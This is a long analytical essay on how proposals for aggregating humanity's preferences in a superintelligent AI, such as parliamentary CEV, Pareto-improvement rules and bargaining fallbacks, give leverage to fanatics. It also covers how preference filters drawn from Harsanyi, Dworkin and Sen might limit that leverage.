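An essay on the website Reducing Suffering supports the reader's factual claims. It argues that in evolved organisms, severe pains tend to be more intense than severe pleasures, but that the processes behind happiness and suffering seem fairly symmetric in principle. It adds that pleasures as intense as the worst pains need not matter as much morally, because preventing suffering is more urgent than creating happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* also denies that equal intensity would make pleasure and pain morally symmetric.

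These moral views can affect how a parliament bargains even if we don't share them, because delegates bargain over what people prefer, and those preferences can include moral views. Suppose a woman is convinced that future minds could feel bliss as intense as any agony. If she would still rather have nothing than an even chance of filling the universe with one or the other, her *H* is above 1. If she thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, her *H* is infinite, and her delegate would give up everything to avoid even a one-in-eight-billion chance of it. If everyone else agreed with her, a single fanatic could extract the whole future.

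Cederborg's main argument for a large gap between the two punishments came in reply to an earlier commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. If people's utilities have a lower limit, the lesser punishment might already be so close to it that the maximum is hardly any worse. Cederborg conceded that the heretics would not accept the lesser punishment in that case, but he thought that a clever enough AI could always find something far worse. A heretic has to be able to comprehend everything that happens in the lesser punishment, whereas the AI would design the maximum punishment to horrify that particular heretic, without having to keep it comprehensible. He compared this to a war between two equally clever AIs, one of which may use only strategies that a human can understand, and said he would bet against the restricted AI even if it started with many more tanks.

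This is a good reason to expect a large gap between the two punishments, but a weaker reason to expect a large *H*, because an AI that can invent incomprehensible horrors can presumably also invent incomprehensible joys. If the best and worst outcomes both became a thousand times more extreme, *H* would stay the same.

Negative skew may have more to do with how modest many people's wishes are. Someone who wants a long and pleasant life among people she loves could have nearly all of it with a tiny part of the future's resources. A few more galaxies would add very little to her best outcome, but a torturer could use them to make her worst outcome worse. Her *H* could therefore be large even if future minds felt happiness and suffering equally strongly. By contrast, someone who thinks that every additional happy mind is as good as an additional suffering mind is bad would have an *H* close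 to 1. Limiting people's utilities wouldn't necessarily remove the difference. If a person's best outcome is worth 1, an outcome with nothing in it is worth 0.99 and the worst outcome is worth 0, then all her utilities lie between 0 and 1, but her *H* is still 99.

The same reader also argued that we need not worry because true fanatics are rare and their votes would count for little. Cederborg answered that parliamentary CEV gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others, whatever population the AI extrapolates, and gives the most to those most determined to do it. On the figures above, the fanatics' influence could be up to 1 + *H* times their share of the population, so a smaller share does make them less dangerous. For 800 people among eight billion to extract even 1% of the future, *H* would have to be about 100,000. An ordinary person's *H* is at least that high if she would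 rather have nothing than take a gamble with a 1-in-100,000 chance of Hell and Heaven otherwise.

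## Vetoes, deadlock and other fallback outcomes

Fanatics gain from refusing to settle in parliamentary CEV because their refusal leaves everyone else facing an apparent chance of Hell. A different fallback would change what they gain. Under many rules, for example, nothing happens unless enough people agree, so a fanatic who refuses can at worst prevent an improvement.

### How much agreement is enough?

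In a LessWrong debate about CEV, one commenter described a dilemma for rules that require agreement before the AI acts. If the AI needs too much agreement, a small group that believes death is good for people may stop it from helping anyone live longer. If it needs too little, 99% of people might agree to kill the other 1% for fun, and the AI would go along with it.

Minority vetoes and majority persecution both depend on the approval threshold. If the AI acts only when a share *t* of people approve, any group larger than 1 − *t* can stop it. To protect 1% of humanity from everyone else, *t* has to be above 99%, but then any other 1% can block a benefit. Similarly, a threshold that protects every group of 800 people lets any 800 fanatics block an action. The same threshold can be too high to allow a benefit and too low to prevent persecution. At 95%, 6% of people could block a cure for ageing,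 and 96% could have the AI persecute the remaining 4%.

The commenter added that CEV cannot choose its own threshold, because the AI needs one before it can combine anybody's wishes. Another participant hoped that nearly everyone would at least agree to leave other people alone. The commenter doubted this, since by a rough estimate tens of per cent of the world's population now reject that principle, for instance because they want to convert others by force. Extrapolation might change their minds, but a designer who is sure that it would could write the principle into the AI directly.

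Yudkowsky's 2004 test of coherence made it easier to block something than to bring it about, especially if people want to rule out only a narrow range of futures. A zealot who wants to stop one sect from worshipping objects to a fairly narrow range, so he needs relatively few allies, though the worshippers' own strong wishes would count against him. Bob, who would rather have no AI than one that lets heretics go unpunished, objects to nearly everything a decent AI might do, so he needs far more support. The test therefore guards against total deadlock better than against small acts of persecution. Neither man could use the test to extract concessions, because the 2004 paper has no delegates who bargain.

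From 1652, the *liberum veto* allowed any single deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, to end a session and cancel every law passed in that session. The Sejm met about 150 times between 1573 and 1763, and about a third of those sessions passed no laws, mostly because of the veto. Under King Augustus III, who reigned from 1733 to 1763, only the 1736 session passed any.

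Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbour, and they bribed Polish deputies to use their vetoes. A perfect delegate would not take bribes, but the veto would still be most useful to people who like deadlock. The Polish veto also covered all of a session's laws, so a deputy who disliked one tax could threaten everything else. A veto in parliamentary CEV would be just as broad, because the delegates vote once, on everything. Polish reformers eventually avoided the veto by calling a special kind of Sejm that decided by majority, and this Sejm abolished the veto in 1791. They could hardly have abolished it under the old rule, and this kind of inertia worried Yudkowsky.

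### When a determined minority wins

A minority can also gain from a high threshold when nobody likes deadlock. *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2007) studies a group that has to choose between two plans, A and B.

Suppose 100 people are choosing between plans A and B, and a plan needs the support of 75. Each person either names a plan or declares herself neutral, which counts as support for both. If only one plan reaches 75, it goes ahead, and if both do, a coin toss decides. If neither does, the group gets nothing, which everyone considers worse than either plan. If 26 people name A, B can get at most 74, so those 26 people have blocked it.

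Naming a plan is risky because its opponents may have blocked it. Suppose that compared with getting nothing, a woman values A at 10 and B at 2. Her choice matters only when she would be the 26th person to name A. If B's supporters have not blocked A, naming it replaces a coin toss between A and B, worth 6 to her, with a certain 10, so she gains 4. If they have blocked it, naming it leads to deadlock instead of B, so she loses 2. She should therefore name A if the first case is at least half as likely as the second. If she valued B at 8 instead, she would gain 1 or lose 8, and she would name A only if the first case was at least eight times as likely as the second.

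Eliaz and colleagues look for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. They set aside fragile ones, in which one side gives up only because each member expects all the others to. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which members of the majority are more willing than members of the minority to insist on their own plan, which gives the majority an advantage in determination as well as numbers.

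There are also equilibria in which the minority is more willing to insist than the majority, if the minority is large enough to block the other plan, the rule requires less than unanimity, and the group is big enough. In all of these equilibria, the minority gets its plan more often than the majority does. People insist more readily when they expect less opposition, so a more insistent minority must be facing fewer opponents who insist.

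For example, suppose 40% of a very large group prefer A, and a plan needs 75%. In one equilibrium, nearly everyone who prefers A names it, nearly everyone who prefers B declares neutrality, and A wins. In another equilibrium, the two sides swap roles and B wins. The people and the rule are the same in both, so the winner depends on which side everyone expects to insist.

Group size matters because people in a small group can't be sure how many allies they have or how strongly those allies feel. Insisting might easily end in deadlock, and the larger side is better placed to take that risk. In a large group the proportions are more predictable, so an expectation that the minority will insist can be self-fulfilling. In one set of calculations, each person had a 40% chance of preferring the minority's plan, and just over a quarter of the group was enough to block. With 4 people only the majority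 equilibrium existed, but minority equilibria had appeared by 12.

A large group has no minority equilibrium if the minority is too small to block. So 1% of humanity could win this way only if a plan needed more than 99% support. But raising the threshold doesn't always help the minority, because it also makes blocking easier for the majority. In an example with 1,000 people, about 40% of them in the minority, a minority equilibrium existed when blocking took 301 people but not when it took 11.

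Bob does not fit the model, because he prefers deadlock to a lenient AI. Eliaz and colleagues only briefly discuss people like him, who would always name their own plan. They believe, but do not prove, that a small proportion of such people would not change the results. Under unanimity, however, one such person is enough to block the other plan, and the rest of the group must then choose between his plan and deadlock.

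How much he gains from this depends on what he wants. If his plan is a worldwide ban on alcohol, most people would probably give in rather than lose everything else an AI could offer. If his plan is to torture heretics, the heretics would rather get nothing from the AI, so the result is deadlock and nobody is tortured. Unlike in the model, delegates in parliamentary CEV would also know how strongly everyone feels and could look for a third plan.

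### Only changes that make nobody worse off

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, proposed keeping the random dictator but limiting the choice to Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. The dictator could not have the heretics tortured, because that would make the heretics worse off.

In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Martin Randall gave an example in which this rule works fairly well. Nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and a machine can make twenty more. Each heretic cares about how much cake he has and about not being tortured. The fanatic likes cake too, but every cake a heretic gets bothers him as much as losing one of his own. He would also enjoy seeing the heretics tortured.

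If the machine gives eleven cakes to the fanatic and one to each heretic, every heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2, so everyone is better off and nobody is tortured. Randall admitted that this isn't especially fair, but he preferred it to what parliamentary CEV might do without the constraint.

The fanatic would refuse anything less than half of the new cakes, because he has to get at least as many as all the heretics together. He would hold to this even if there were nine billion heretics, because his leverage comes from his veto and his resentment rather than his share of the population.

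A second fanatic who resents everyone else's cake, including the first fanatic's, would spoil the deal. Each fanatic would need at least as much cake as everybody else put together. That is possible only if the two of them split all the cakes evenly and the others get nothing, and then neither fanatic is better off than before.

Less resentful fanatics need smaller shares. If a fanatic dislikes someone else getting a cake as much as he dislikes losing *r* of his own, he needs a share of *r*/(1 + *r*). If 800 fanatics all resent one another, *r* has to be below 1/799 for anything to be left for other people. Fanatics who share a creed and don't resent one another would be easier to satisfy.

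Cederborg replied that the rule permits no action at all if there is one person like Bob and one heretic, Dave, who refuses to be punished. An AI that punishes Dave leaves him worse off than he would be without it. An AI that doesn't punish him leaves Bob worse off, because Bob considers a lenient AI worse than none.

Randall hoped that the enormous number of reachable stars would leave room for a deal. Cederborg answered that the number of options makes no difference if one person demands what another refuses. A smarter AI would only confirm that it has no permissible action. It also couldn't satisfy Bob by building a successor that is unable to punish anyone, since Bob would see that as another way of letting heretics go unpunished.

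Bob's refusal prevents an outcome he hates, but it doesn't get anyone punished or get him paid. He may not even be happy with the result, because an AI that does nothing once built still lets heretics go unpunished.

Randall therefore suggested comparing each proposal with what would happen if the AI were built but did nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's existence, because it would exist either way. Cederborg responded with Bob2, who agrees with Bob except that he doesn't count an AI as a person if it never acts. Bob2 wouldn't object to an idle AI, but he would object as soon as it did something without punishing heretics. Randall found Bob2 less convincing than Bob, and thought the new comparison was an improvement.

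Two other characters, Gregg and Jeff, would be a problem whatever starting point the AI compared its proposals with. Both are committed to making heretics suffer, but they define heresy differently, and every possible person is a heretic to at least one of them. Any change that improves someone's life therefore makes the world worse by Gregg's or Jeff's standards. If the starting point were a world in which everyone felt as if they were on fire, the rule would forbid the AI to relieve anyone's suffering. Cederborg concedes that people this rigid must be rare, but the rule fails if even one pair like Gregg and Jeff exists.

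An AI that applied the definition of a Pareto improvement literally, to everyone's extrapolated preferences, would give each person a veto over everything. Economists use Pareto improvements all the time without this difficulty. Cederborg imagines an economist, Erik, who says his policy would make everyone better off. If someone pointed out that the policy would also help heretics, and that some people want heretics to burn in hell, Erik would reply that economic policy need not satisfy those people, whom he had left out without ever deciding to.

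### Ignoring the people who cannot be bought

Cederborg thinks that if we fixed this by following Erik's example and ignoring the few people whom no offer could satisfy, people much like Bob who can only just be satisfied would dominate the result.

The cakes show how this might happen. Suppose there is one fanatic, whom the AI has to leave no worse off:

| Own cakes he would give up to stop others getting one | Smallest share he would accept |
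|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

The more he resents other people's good fortune, the more he gets, as long as the AI still counts him. If the AI ignores anyone who demands more than 95%, it excludes the man in the bottom row, but the man in the row above can still take 90%. A lower limit would leave more for everyone else, but in choosing it the designers would be deciding how much a fanatic may extract.

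Cederborg thinks fanatics would bargain over the conditions in which other people live, rather than mainly for resources. Anyone the AI still counts would have some protection, because no deal could leave them worse off than they would be without an AI. People it ignores would have none, and Dave might be one of them. He will not accept punishment, whatever he is offered in return, so a rule that ignores everyone with a non-negotiable demand would ignore him as well as Bob.

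Cederborg therefore expects many of the people left out to find the result worse than extinction, and many of those included to find it only slightly better. He bases this on an analogy with parliamentary CEV and doesn't derive it from a precise rule. Much would depend on whom the AI ignored and on how good their lives would have been without it.

### Equal shares of resources

A fallback could also give each person control of a share of the resources. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) develops this idea for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory has an imagined representative, who owns a share of the person's resources in proportion to how probable that person thinks the theory is. The representatives can trade, and if they don't, each spends their own share as they like.

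In their main example, Jane is giving away her savings. She is torn equally between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create anyone. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her money that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and a malaria charity. The value of her donations is

10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*

according to utilitarianism, and

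−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

according to anti-natalism. If each representative spends half of the money on its favourite cause, the two donations cancel out and both totals are 0. If they give everything to the malaria charity, both totals are 3. This is the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, so it is what Nash's rule recommends.

Now suppose that an AI divides the world's resources equally among people instead of theories. This sounds much safer than a lottery, because 1% of people would control only 1% of the resources. But if they can use that 1% to hurt others, the fallback may be no better. With *e* and *H* as before, and each side's effect proportional to its resources, the fallback is worth

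(1 − *e*) − *eH*

to the others, exactly as in the lottery. In Yudkowsky's example, where *H* is 100, the fanatics' 1% does slightly more harm than the other 99% does good, so the others would still rather surrender everything.

Equal shares could even be worse than the lottery. If there are 10²⁴ stars within reach, 800 people among eight billion would be certain to get 10¹⁷ of them, which might well be enough to make everyone else's life as bad as it could be. They would have only a one-in-ten-million chance of winning the lottery.

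But if nobody may use her share to harm other people, the others can count on getting 1 − *e* and have no reason to make concessions to the fanatics in exchange for being left alone. This guarantee comes from the ban on harm, a personal protection that designers could also combine with other fallbacks. Kaczmarek and colleagues took their idea from markets, in which owning a hammer doesn't entitle anyone to hit people with it. Their model contains no such ban, though, so the anti-natalist representative can use its half to undo the utilitarian's work.

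The AI also can't divide everything into shares. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, a choice where no halfway option would satisfy anyone. They suggest giving each representative a lottery ticket for such cases, which brings back the random-dictator fallback. In another version, the representatives bargain as if there will be a lottery, but the agent then does whatever was most likely to win it, much as in Bostrom's parliament. The choice of a successor AI might well be indivisible in this way.

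In *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out a further limit of Nash's rule when a lottery is the fallback. If there are only two options, the rule always recommends the lottery itself, because any change in the odds that pleases one side displeases the other. Someone who is 90% confident that eating meat is fine and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong should apparently eat it with a probability of 90%.

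The rule also gives almost no guidance if one party is completely indifferent. That party gains 0 whatever happens, so the product of everyone's gains is always 0. An AI could safely leave out a person who doesn't care about anything. But if the fallback were a world without AI, no agreement would qualify with both Bob and Dave included, because Nash's rule allows only agreements that leave nobody worse off than the fallback.

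### Threats and sincere hostility

When people bargain in ordinary life, they can change the fallback by preparing to hurt each other. Suppose Mia and Otto could earn $200 by working together and nothing by working apart. Otto could also wreck Mia's workshop, which would cost her $1,000. He wouldn't enjoy it, and the effort would be as bad for him as losing $20.

If they both simply walk away when the talks fail, the fallback is worth 0 to each of them and Nash's rule gives them $100 each. But the rule takes the fallback as given. Another rule, the *CoCo value* (short for cooperative-competitive), works it out from what each person could do to the other:

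1. Mia and Otto each start with half of what they could earn together, which is $100.
2. They imagine a fight in which each tries to do as well as possible compared with the other. Otto wrecks the workshop, which leaves him at −$20 and Mia at −$1,000, so he is $980 ahead.
3. Mia pays Otto half of his lead, which is $490.

Otto ends up with $590. Mia ends up with −$390, so she gives up all her earnings and pays him $390 from her savings. He never touches the workshop, and would have lost money if he had.

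The pseudonymous writer Diffractor objects to this result in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* because the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt their opponents, even if they never use them. Diffractor tentatively proposes a fallback in which each person does what is best for herself, given what the other will do if the talks fail. The two then split the gains from cooperation equally. Otto would have no reason to wreck the workshop if the talks had already failed, so the fallback is 0 for both and they get $100 each.

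Now suppose Otto hates Mia and would enjoy wrecking her workshop as much as winning $20. Each entry in this table gives Otto's result and then Mia's:

| Rule | Otto would dislike wrecking it | Otto would enjoy wrecking it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule, if both would walk away | $100, $100 | $100, $100 |
| CoCo value | $590, −$390 | $610, −$410 |
| Diffractor's proposal | $100, $100 | $610, −$410 |

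Diffractor's proposal removes the effect of a threat that Otto makes only for gain, but not the effect of sincere hostility. If he really would wreck the workshop, the fallback is $20 for him and −$1,000 for Mia, and splitting the gains equally from there gives the same result as the CoCo value. The top row protects Mia from both kinds of threat, but only because it assumes that Otto will walk away. If the fallback were a wrecked workshop, Nash's rule would also make her pay him. Cederborg's fanatics and Yudkowsky's spoilants are sincere, so they would lose nothing under Diffractor's proposal.

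Otto would also be $510 better off if he could learn to enjoy hurting Mia before they bargained. A commenter on Diffractor's post noted that the proposal gives people a reason to change their preferences in advance, but didn't consider this a very strong objection. An AI might be able to tell that Otto had cultivated his hatred to get a better deal, but it would still need a reason to disregard a hatred he now sincerely endorses.

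The same commenter questioned whether threats like the original Otto's are empty. If a policy of carrying them out makes other people give in, a rational person might adopt that policy and stick to it. Diffractor thinks the CoCo value wrongly assumes that having more options can never hurt you. For example, if two drivers are heading straight for each other and one car has no steering wheel, the other driver has to swerve. A steering wheel would give the first driver another option but weaken his bargaining position, because the other driver could reasonably expect him to swerve some of the time.

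Diffractor presents the proposal as unfinished. A game can have many fallbacks in which each person does what is best for herself, and it isn't clear which to use. With more than two people, the value a group can secure for itself also depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights, so there is no agreed way to apply the proposal to eight billion delegates.

Another suggestion in the comments was to use whatever would actually happen if the talks failed as the fallback. People who always reach an agreement never see that outcome. But the delegates in parliamentary CEV have no workshops that they could wreck if talks failed, and whoever designs the AI largely decides what happens if they don't agree.

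### If the AI does nothing

The designers could have the AI shut itself down, or do nothing, unless everyone agrees. Yudkowsky wanted something like this in 2004, when he said the attempt should stop safely if humankind turned out to want nothing coherent.

Under this fallback, fanatics can no longer bring about Hell by refusing, so *H* no longer enters the calculation and they lose the power they got from other people's fear of Hell. In Yudkowsky's example, the other 99% would prefer this fallback to the lottery.

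But it gives power to anyone who doesn't mind if the AI does nothing. Suppose all but one of the people value a share of the future in proportion to its size and value a world without AI at 0. The other person is fairly content with a world without AI, which he values at a fraction *b* of what he would get from owning the whole future. If there are *N* people, Nash's rule gives him a share of

*b* + (1 − *b*)/*N*.

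| Value to him of a world without AI (*b*) | His share among 100 people | His share among 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | One eight-billionth |
| 0.1 | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | 90% |
| 1 | No deal | No deal |

His share hardly depends on how many other people there are. Under the random-dictator fallback, a single fanatic among eight billion can extract a lot only if the others' *H* is enormous. Here he can take half of the future just by being hard to please. Even someone who isn't hostile could do this, if he is happy with his life and suspicious of machines. Someone dying of a disease the AI could cure would be in a much weaker position, because she needs an agreement.

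Bob belongs in the bottom row because he prefers a world without AI to anything the others would accept. Deadlock gives him that world, and everyone else loses whatever the AI could have done for them.

People disagree about how bad such a deadlock would be. The LessWrong commenter who described the dilemma about thresholds thought a CEV that did nothing might well be worse than one that started with a less correct threshold. Cederborg expects most AIs that do what a group wants to be worse than extinction for the group's individual members, so he has much less reason to regret an AI that does nothing.

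Doing nothing may not last either. Randall pointed out that if the AI does nothing, its makers will probably try something else, or another group will. Bob would then have to compare a deal now with whatever they build next. He has a reason to settle if he expects the next AI to ignore people like him, but even more reason to refuse if he expects it to punish heretics.

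## Giving each person control over preferences about them

Designers could also keep the random-dictator fallback and change which preferences the delegates represent. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg adds a rule to parliamentary CEV. The AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if the preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI doing so. The rule gives the same protection to everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

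Suppose Steve's neighbour wants him to recover from an illness, his sister wants him to sing at her wedding, and a fanatic wants him to burn. The neighbour's wish counts because it is a form of concern for Steve. The sister's wish counts if Steve approves. The fanatic's wish is not a form of concern, and Steve would not approve, so the AI ignores it. The AI still counts everything else the fanatic wants, such as a large garden.

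Under this rule, delegates represent only the preferences that count, so none has a reason to vote for the maximum punishment, and the heretics don't have to concede anything to prevent it. In Yudkowsky's example, 99% of people would have given up the whole future to avoid a 1% chance of Hell. If the worst the other 1% can now do is keep everything for themselves, the 99% would give up at most 1% of the future to avoid the lottery.

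Cederborg thinks that giving each person meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts is necessary for safety, but not sufficient. He wants this protection to apply when the AI adopts its preferences, because it is hard to protect someone from a clever AI that already wants to hurt her. For example, if the designers only forbade such an AI to touch Steve, it could harm whatever Steve cares about.

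### What is a preference about?

To apply the rule, the AI has to work out whom a preference is about and whether it is a form of concern.

Suppose a woman wants Steve to suffer because she thinks that suffering will save his soul. If she is wrong about how souls work, extrapolation will correct her belief. But she might hold, as a matter of value, that severe penance makes a person's life better for him, however much he hates it. She sincerely wishes Steve well, so if the AI judges concern by her motives, her wish counts and the threat returns. The AI can exclude her wish by instead judging concern by what a well-informed Steve would consider good for him.

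Cederborg says that the rule works on essentially any common-sense reading of its terms, and few people would call torture a form of concern. Milder cases are harder to judge, because many people would say that a man who wants to stop Steve drinking for Steve's own good is concerned about him, even if Steve wants to be left alone. The designers could drop the exception for concern and rely on Steve's approval, but then other people's concern for a baby would count only if the AI could work out what the baby would approve of.

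Another fanatic might want to destroy something Steve loves, such as an old chapel. If he wants to pull it down because Steve loves it, his wish is about Steve, and the AI ignores it. If he has never heard of Steve and considers the chapel idolatrous, his wish is about the chapel, and Steve has no more say over it than anyone else. The AI could treat any preference that affects something Steve loves as a preference about Steve. But the fanatic also cares what happens to the chapel, so he could object to Steve's wish to preserve it on the same grounds.

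A fanatic might want to create new minds and hurt them. If she does this to torment Steve, who cares about them, her wish is about Steve, so Cederborg's rule gives him control over it. But a sadist may want minds to be in agony for its own sake. The rule covers only the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates, which excludes minds that do not exist yet, so the sadist's wish counts. If other people dread that outcome as much as their own punishment, the sadist has as much leverage as before.

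Extending the rule to future minds would help, but the AI could create minds that approve of being hurt. Cederborg's rule requires only approval, so the designers would need a stricter rule for new minds, such as one that also requires the treatment to be good for them.

Some demands are not about any person. In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines two followers of ancient Egyptian religion, Intef and Ahmose. Long ago, builders used the stones of a ruined temple for a newer one, which later fell too. Intef thinks that anyone who can rebuild the older temple with the stones must do so. Ahmose thinks the same about the newer temple. Each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the other temple or neither.

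Either demand would be easy to meet on its own, and neither man wishes anyone ill. But if the AI may make only Pareto improvements, the two men block everything, even if the AI ignores every preference that refers to a human being. Ignoring their opinions of the AI might not help either. Cederborg supposes that if the AI does nothing, somebody will later launch another AI that kills everyone and destroys the stones. Both men would regard that as an accident and prefer it to a deliberate decision to build the wrong temple. But they would have no special advantage in a parliamentary negotiation, because hardly anyone dreads either temple.

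A demand that isn't about any person can still be terrible for everyone. Suppose a man values only a world whose entire surface is polished marble. He does not want to hurt anyone, but billions of people would lose their homes. Since he cares about a single outcome, he has no use for a compromise, and he would lose the final vote in Bostrom's parliament. But a man who wanted as much marble as possible could accept half a continent, and other people might offer it to him to avoid the risk of losing everything. Cederborg's rule would not remove this bargaining power, which comes from how much other people dread the result, because the rule gives people control only over preferences about them.

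Many ordinary preferences are about two people at once, such as Anna's wish that Steve not hit her. Her wish is about Steve, but it isn't concern for him, and he may not approve of it. The AI has to count it anyway, so it needs some way to decide that what happens to Anna's body is up to her. A vegan's wish that Steve stop slaughtering pigs is harder to classify. It counts if it is a wish about pigs, but if it is a wish about Steve, he can have it ignored, and the animals lose the protection that Yudkowsky hoped a determined minority would give them.

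Cederborg admits it will often be unclear whether a design gives people the influence he has in mind. He finds clear failures more useful, because a design that lacks a necessary feature can be ruled out.

### Removing only the hostile preferences

Martin Randall suggested a simpler filter in the same discussion. The AI would remove only preferences for making other people's lives go worse by their own standards. It would keep a preference that somebody stop cracking his knuckles, but remove a preference that he suffer. If a fanatic merely enjoyed the sight of heretics burning, the AI could show him realistic images of it without hurting anyone.

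Cederborg replied that many people who want others to suffer terribly would pass this test. Bob objects to a lenient AI because he considers it unethical, and he need not want anyone to suffer for its own sake. Cederborg also describes George, who thinks it would be "sort of nice" if heretics were in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret. The AI would identify that situation by studying George, without needing to ask what the heretics want. The images would not satisfy George either, because he cares about what happens to heretics, not what he sees.

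So a list of forbidden motives will probably leave some out. Steve's veto would cover George's wish whatever its motive, provided that the AI recognises a wish about "heretics" as a wish about Steve. It is less clear that the veto covers Bob's dislike of a lenient AI, because Bob could say that this preference is about the AI. Cederborg needs the AI to see that Bob is judging how it treats Steve. That reading is sensible, but it makes the limits of Steve's control harder to define, since people have opinions about how an AI should treat nearly everyone.

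### Which preferences should count?

Philosophers and economists were already arguing about such filters in the 1970s. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior*, the economist John Harsanyi (1977) defended a form of utilitarianism close to value extrapolation, based on what people would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a good state of mind for making choices. He excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survived this idealisation. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help him hurt another. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences do not count.

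In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished *personal preferences*, which are about a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external preferences*, which are about how other people should fare. He argued that utilitarians should count only personal preferences if they want to treat people as equals. In one of his examples, a community must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre.

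Suppose a town of 100 residents must choose between building a theatre and a pool. Forty want to watch plays and 35 want to swim. The other 25 would use neither, but think plays are immoral. If everyone's preferences count, the pool wins by 60 to 40. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by 40 to 35. Dworkin thought the first result is unfair to theatregoers, who lose because other people think badly of what they enjoy. He also objected to counting kind external preferences. If the 25 had supported the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers would have benefited from other people's votes as well as their own, which he called double counting.

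The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that nobody is counted twice. Each of the 25 people has one vote. The arithmetic seems right, but a critic of external preferences can drop the phrase "double counting" and still say that how much Steve suffers should not depend on how many people dislike him.

The three filters give different results:

| Preference | Harsanyi | Dworkin | Cederborg |
|---|---|---|---|
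| Steve should suffer because I hate him | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| Steve should suffer because he deserves it | Unclear | Ignore | Ignore |
| Steve should recover from his illness | Count | Ignore | Count |
| Steve should sing at my wedding | Count | Partly personal | Count if Steve approves |

The second row matters most for Bob. He may feel no malice towards heretics but believe that justice requires their punishment, so a filter for antisocial feelings could miss his preference. Dworkin's and Cederborg's filters exclude it because they depend on whom a preference is about. Cederborg's also keeps the good wishes that Dworkin's would exclude.

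Dworkin did not think that a real government could apply his filter. Ballots do not record people's reasons, and the two kinds of preference are often hard to separate. A racist may want white classmates for his own comfort, but he would not have this personal preference without his contempt for other people. Dworkin therefore supported individual rights, which protect people from the decisions that external preferences are most likely to distort. An AI that could read people's extrapolated preferences could find out their reasons more easily, but it would still have to decide how to treat the preference of a fanatic who says he only wants to live in a town without heretics.

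### Two people and one book

Cederborg pointed Randall to a result by the economist Amartya Sen (1970), who showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that even very small personal rights can conflict with what everybody prefers. Sen's example involves a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. They rank three outcomes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
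| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather suffer through the book himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would enjoy reading it, but he would get more enjoyment from making the prude read it.

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The lewd man prefers reading it, so his reading it has to rank above nobody reading it. The prude prefers not to read it, so nobody reading it has to rank above the prude reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so a ranking that respects unanimous preferences has to put those two outcomes in that order. Every outcome then ranks below another one, so society can't choose any of them without violating a right or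 a unanimous preference.

Sen proved that no rule can work for all possible preferences, always follow unanimous ones, and also give even two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

Cederborg's rule avoids the cycle by ignoring some of the preferences that produce it. First suppose that only approval matters, and that neither man approves of the other's wishes about him. The AI then considers only whether each man wants to read the book himself. Only the lewd man does, so he reads it, although both men would prefer that the prude read it.

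The exception for concern complicates this. In Sen's story, the prude worries about the book's influence on the lewd man, whom he considers gullible. If this is concern for the lewd man's well-being, it counts, and the prude gets a say in what the lewd man reads. The lewd man gets no say in what the prude reads, because his wish to annoy the prude does not count.

The two men could also make a deal in which each approves the other's wish about him. All their preferences would then count, and the prude would read the book, as both prefer. *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (Gibbard, 1974) proposes something similar, letting people waive a right when using it would leave them no better off. The deal seems harmless here because nobody is threatening anyone. But if an AI let people trade their approval, a fanatic could offer a desperate man something he badly needs if he consents to being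 hurt, and people can be that desperate even without the threat of Hell.

Sen suggested that liberty may depend in the end on people coming to respect one another's personal choices. If extrapolation led everyone to do so, Cederborg's rule would make little difference.

### Dave's knuckles

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that an AI cannot both give people control over preferences about them and do what a group wants. He imagines billions of people, including a man named Dave (not the heretic) who cracks his knuckles. Dave wants to keep liking this habit, but everybody else wants him to stop liking it. The AI could change him without any side effects.

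Cederborg rules out every other consideration by stipulating that the people agree about everything else and feel equally strongly about Dave's knuckles. Nobody thinks that changing Dave would violate his rights, and nobody cares about individual autonomy or about whether the group gets its way. They all agree that the will of the group is to stop the knuckle-cracking.

To do what this group wants, an AI must change Dave, and so adopt a preference about him over which he had no control. No AI can therefore both follow the group and give Dave control. Cederborg concludes that all group-based designs, including every version of CEV, lack a feature necessary for safety.

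The argument depends on what it means to do what a group wants. An AI that used Dworkin's filter would count only Dave's own preference here, so it would leave him alone. An AI that acted only on unanimous wishes would also leave him alone. Cederborg would say that neither AI does what the group wants, which is a fair use of the words. But then his conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because someone could still combine everyone's preferences with a rule that protects Dave.

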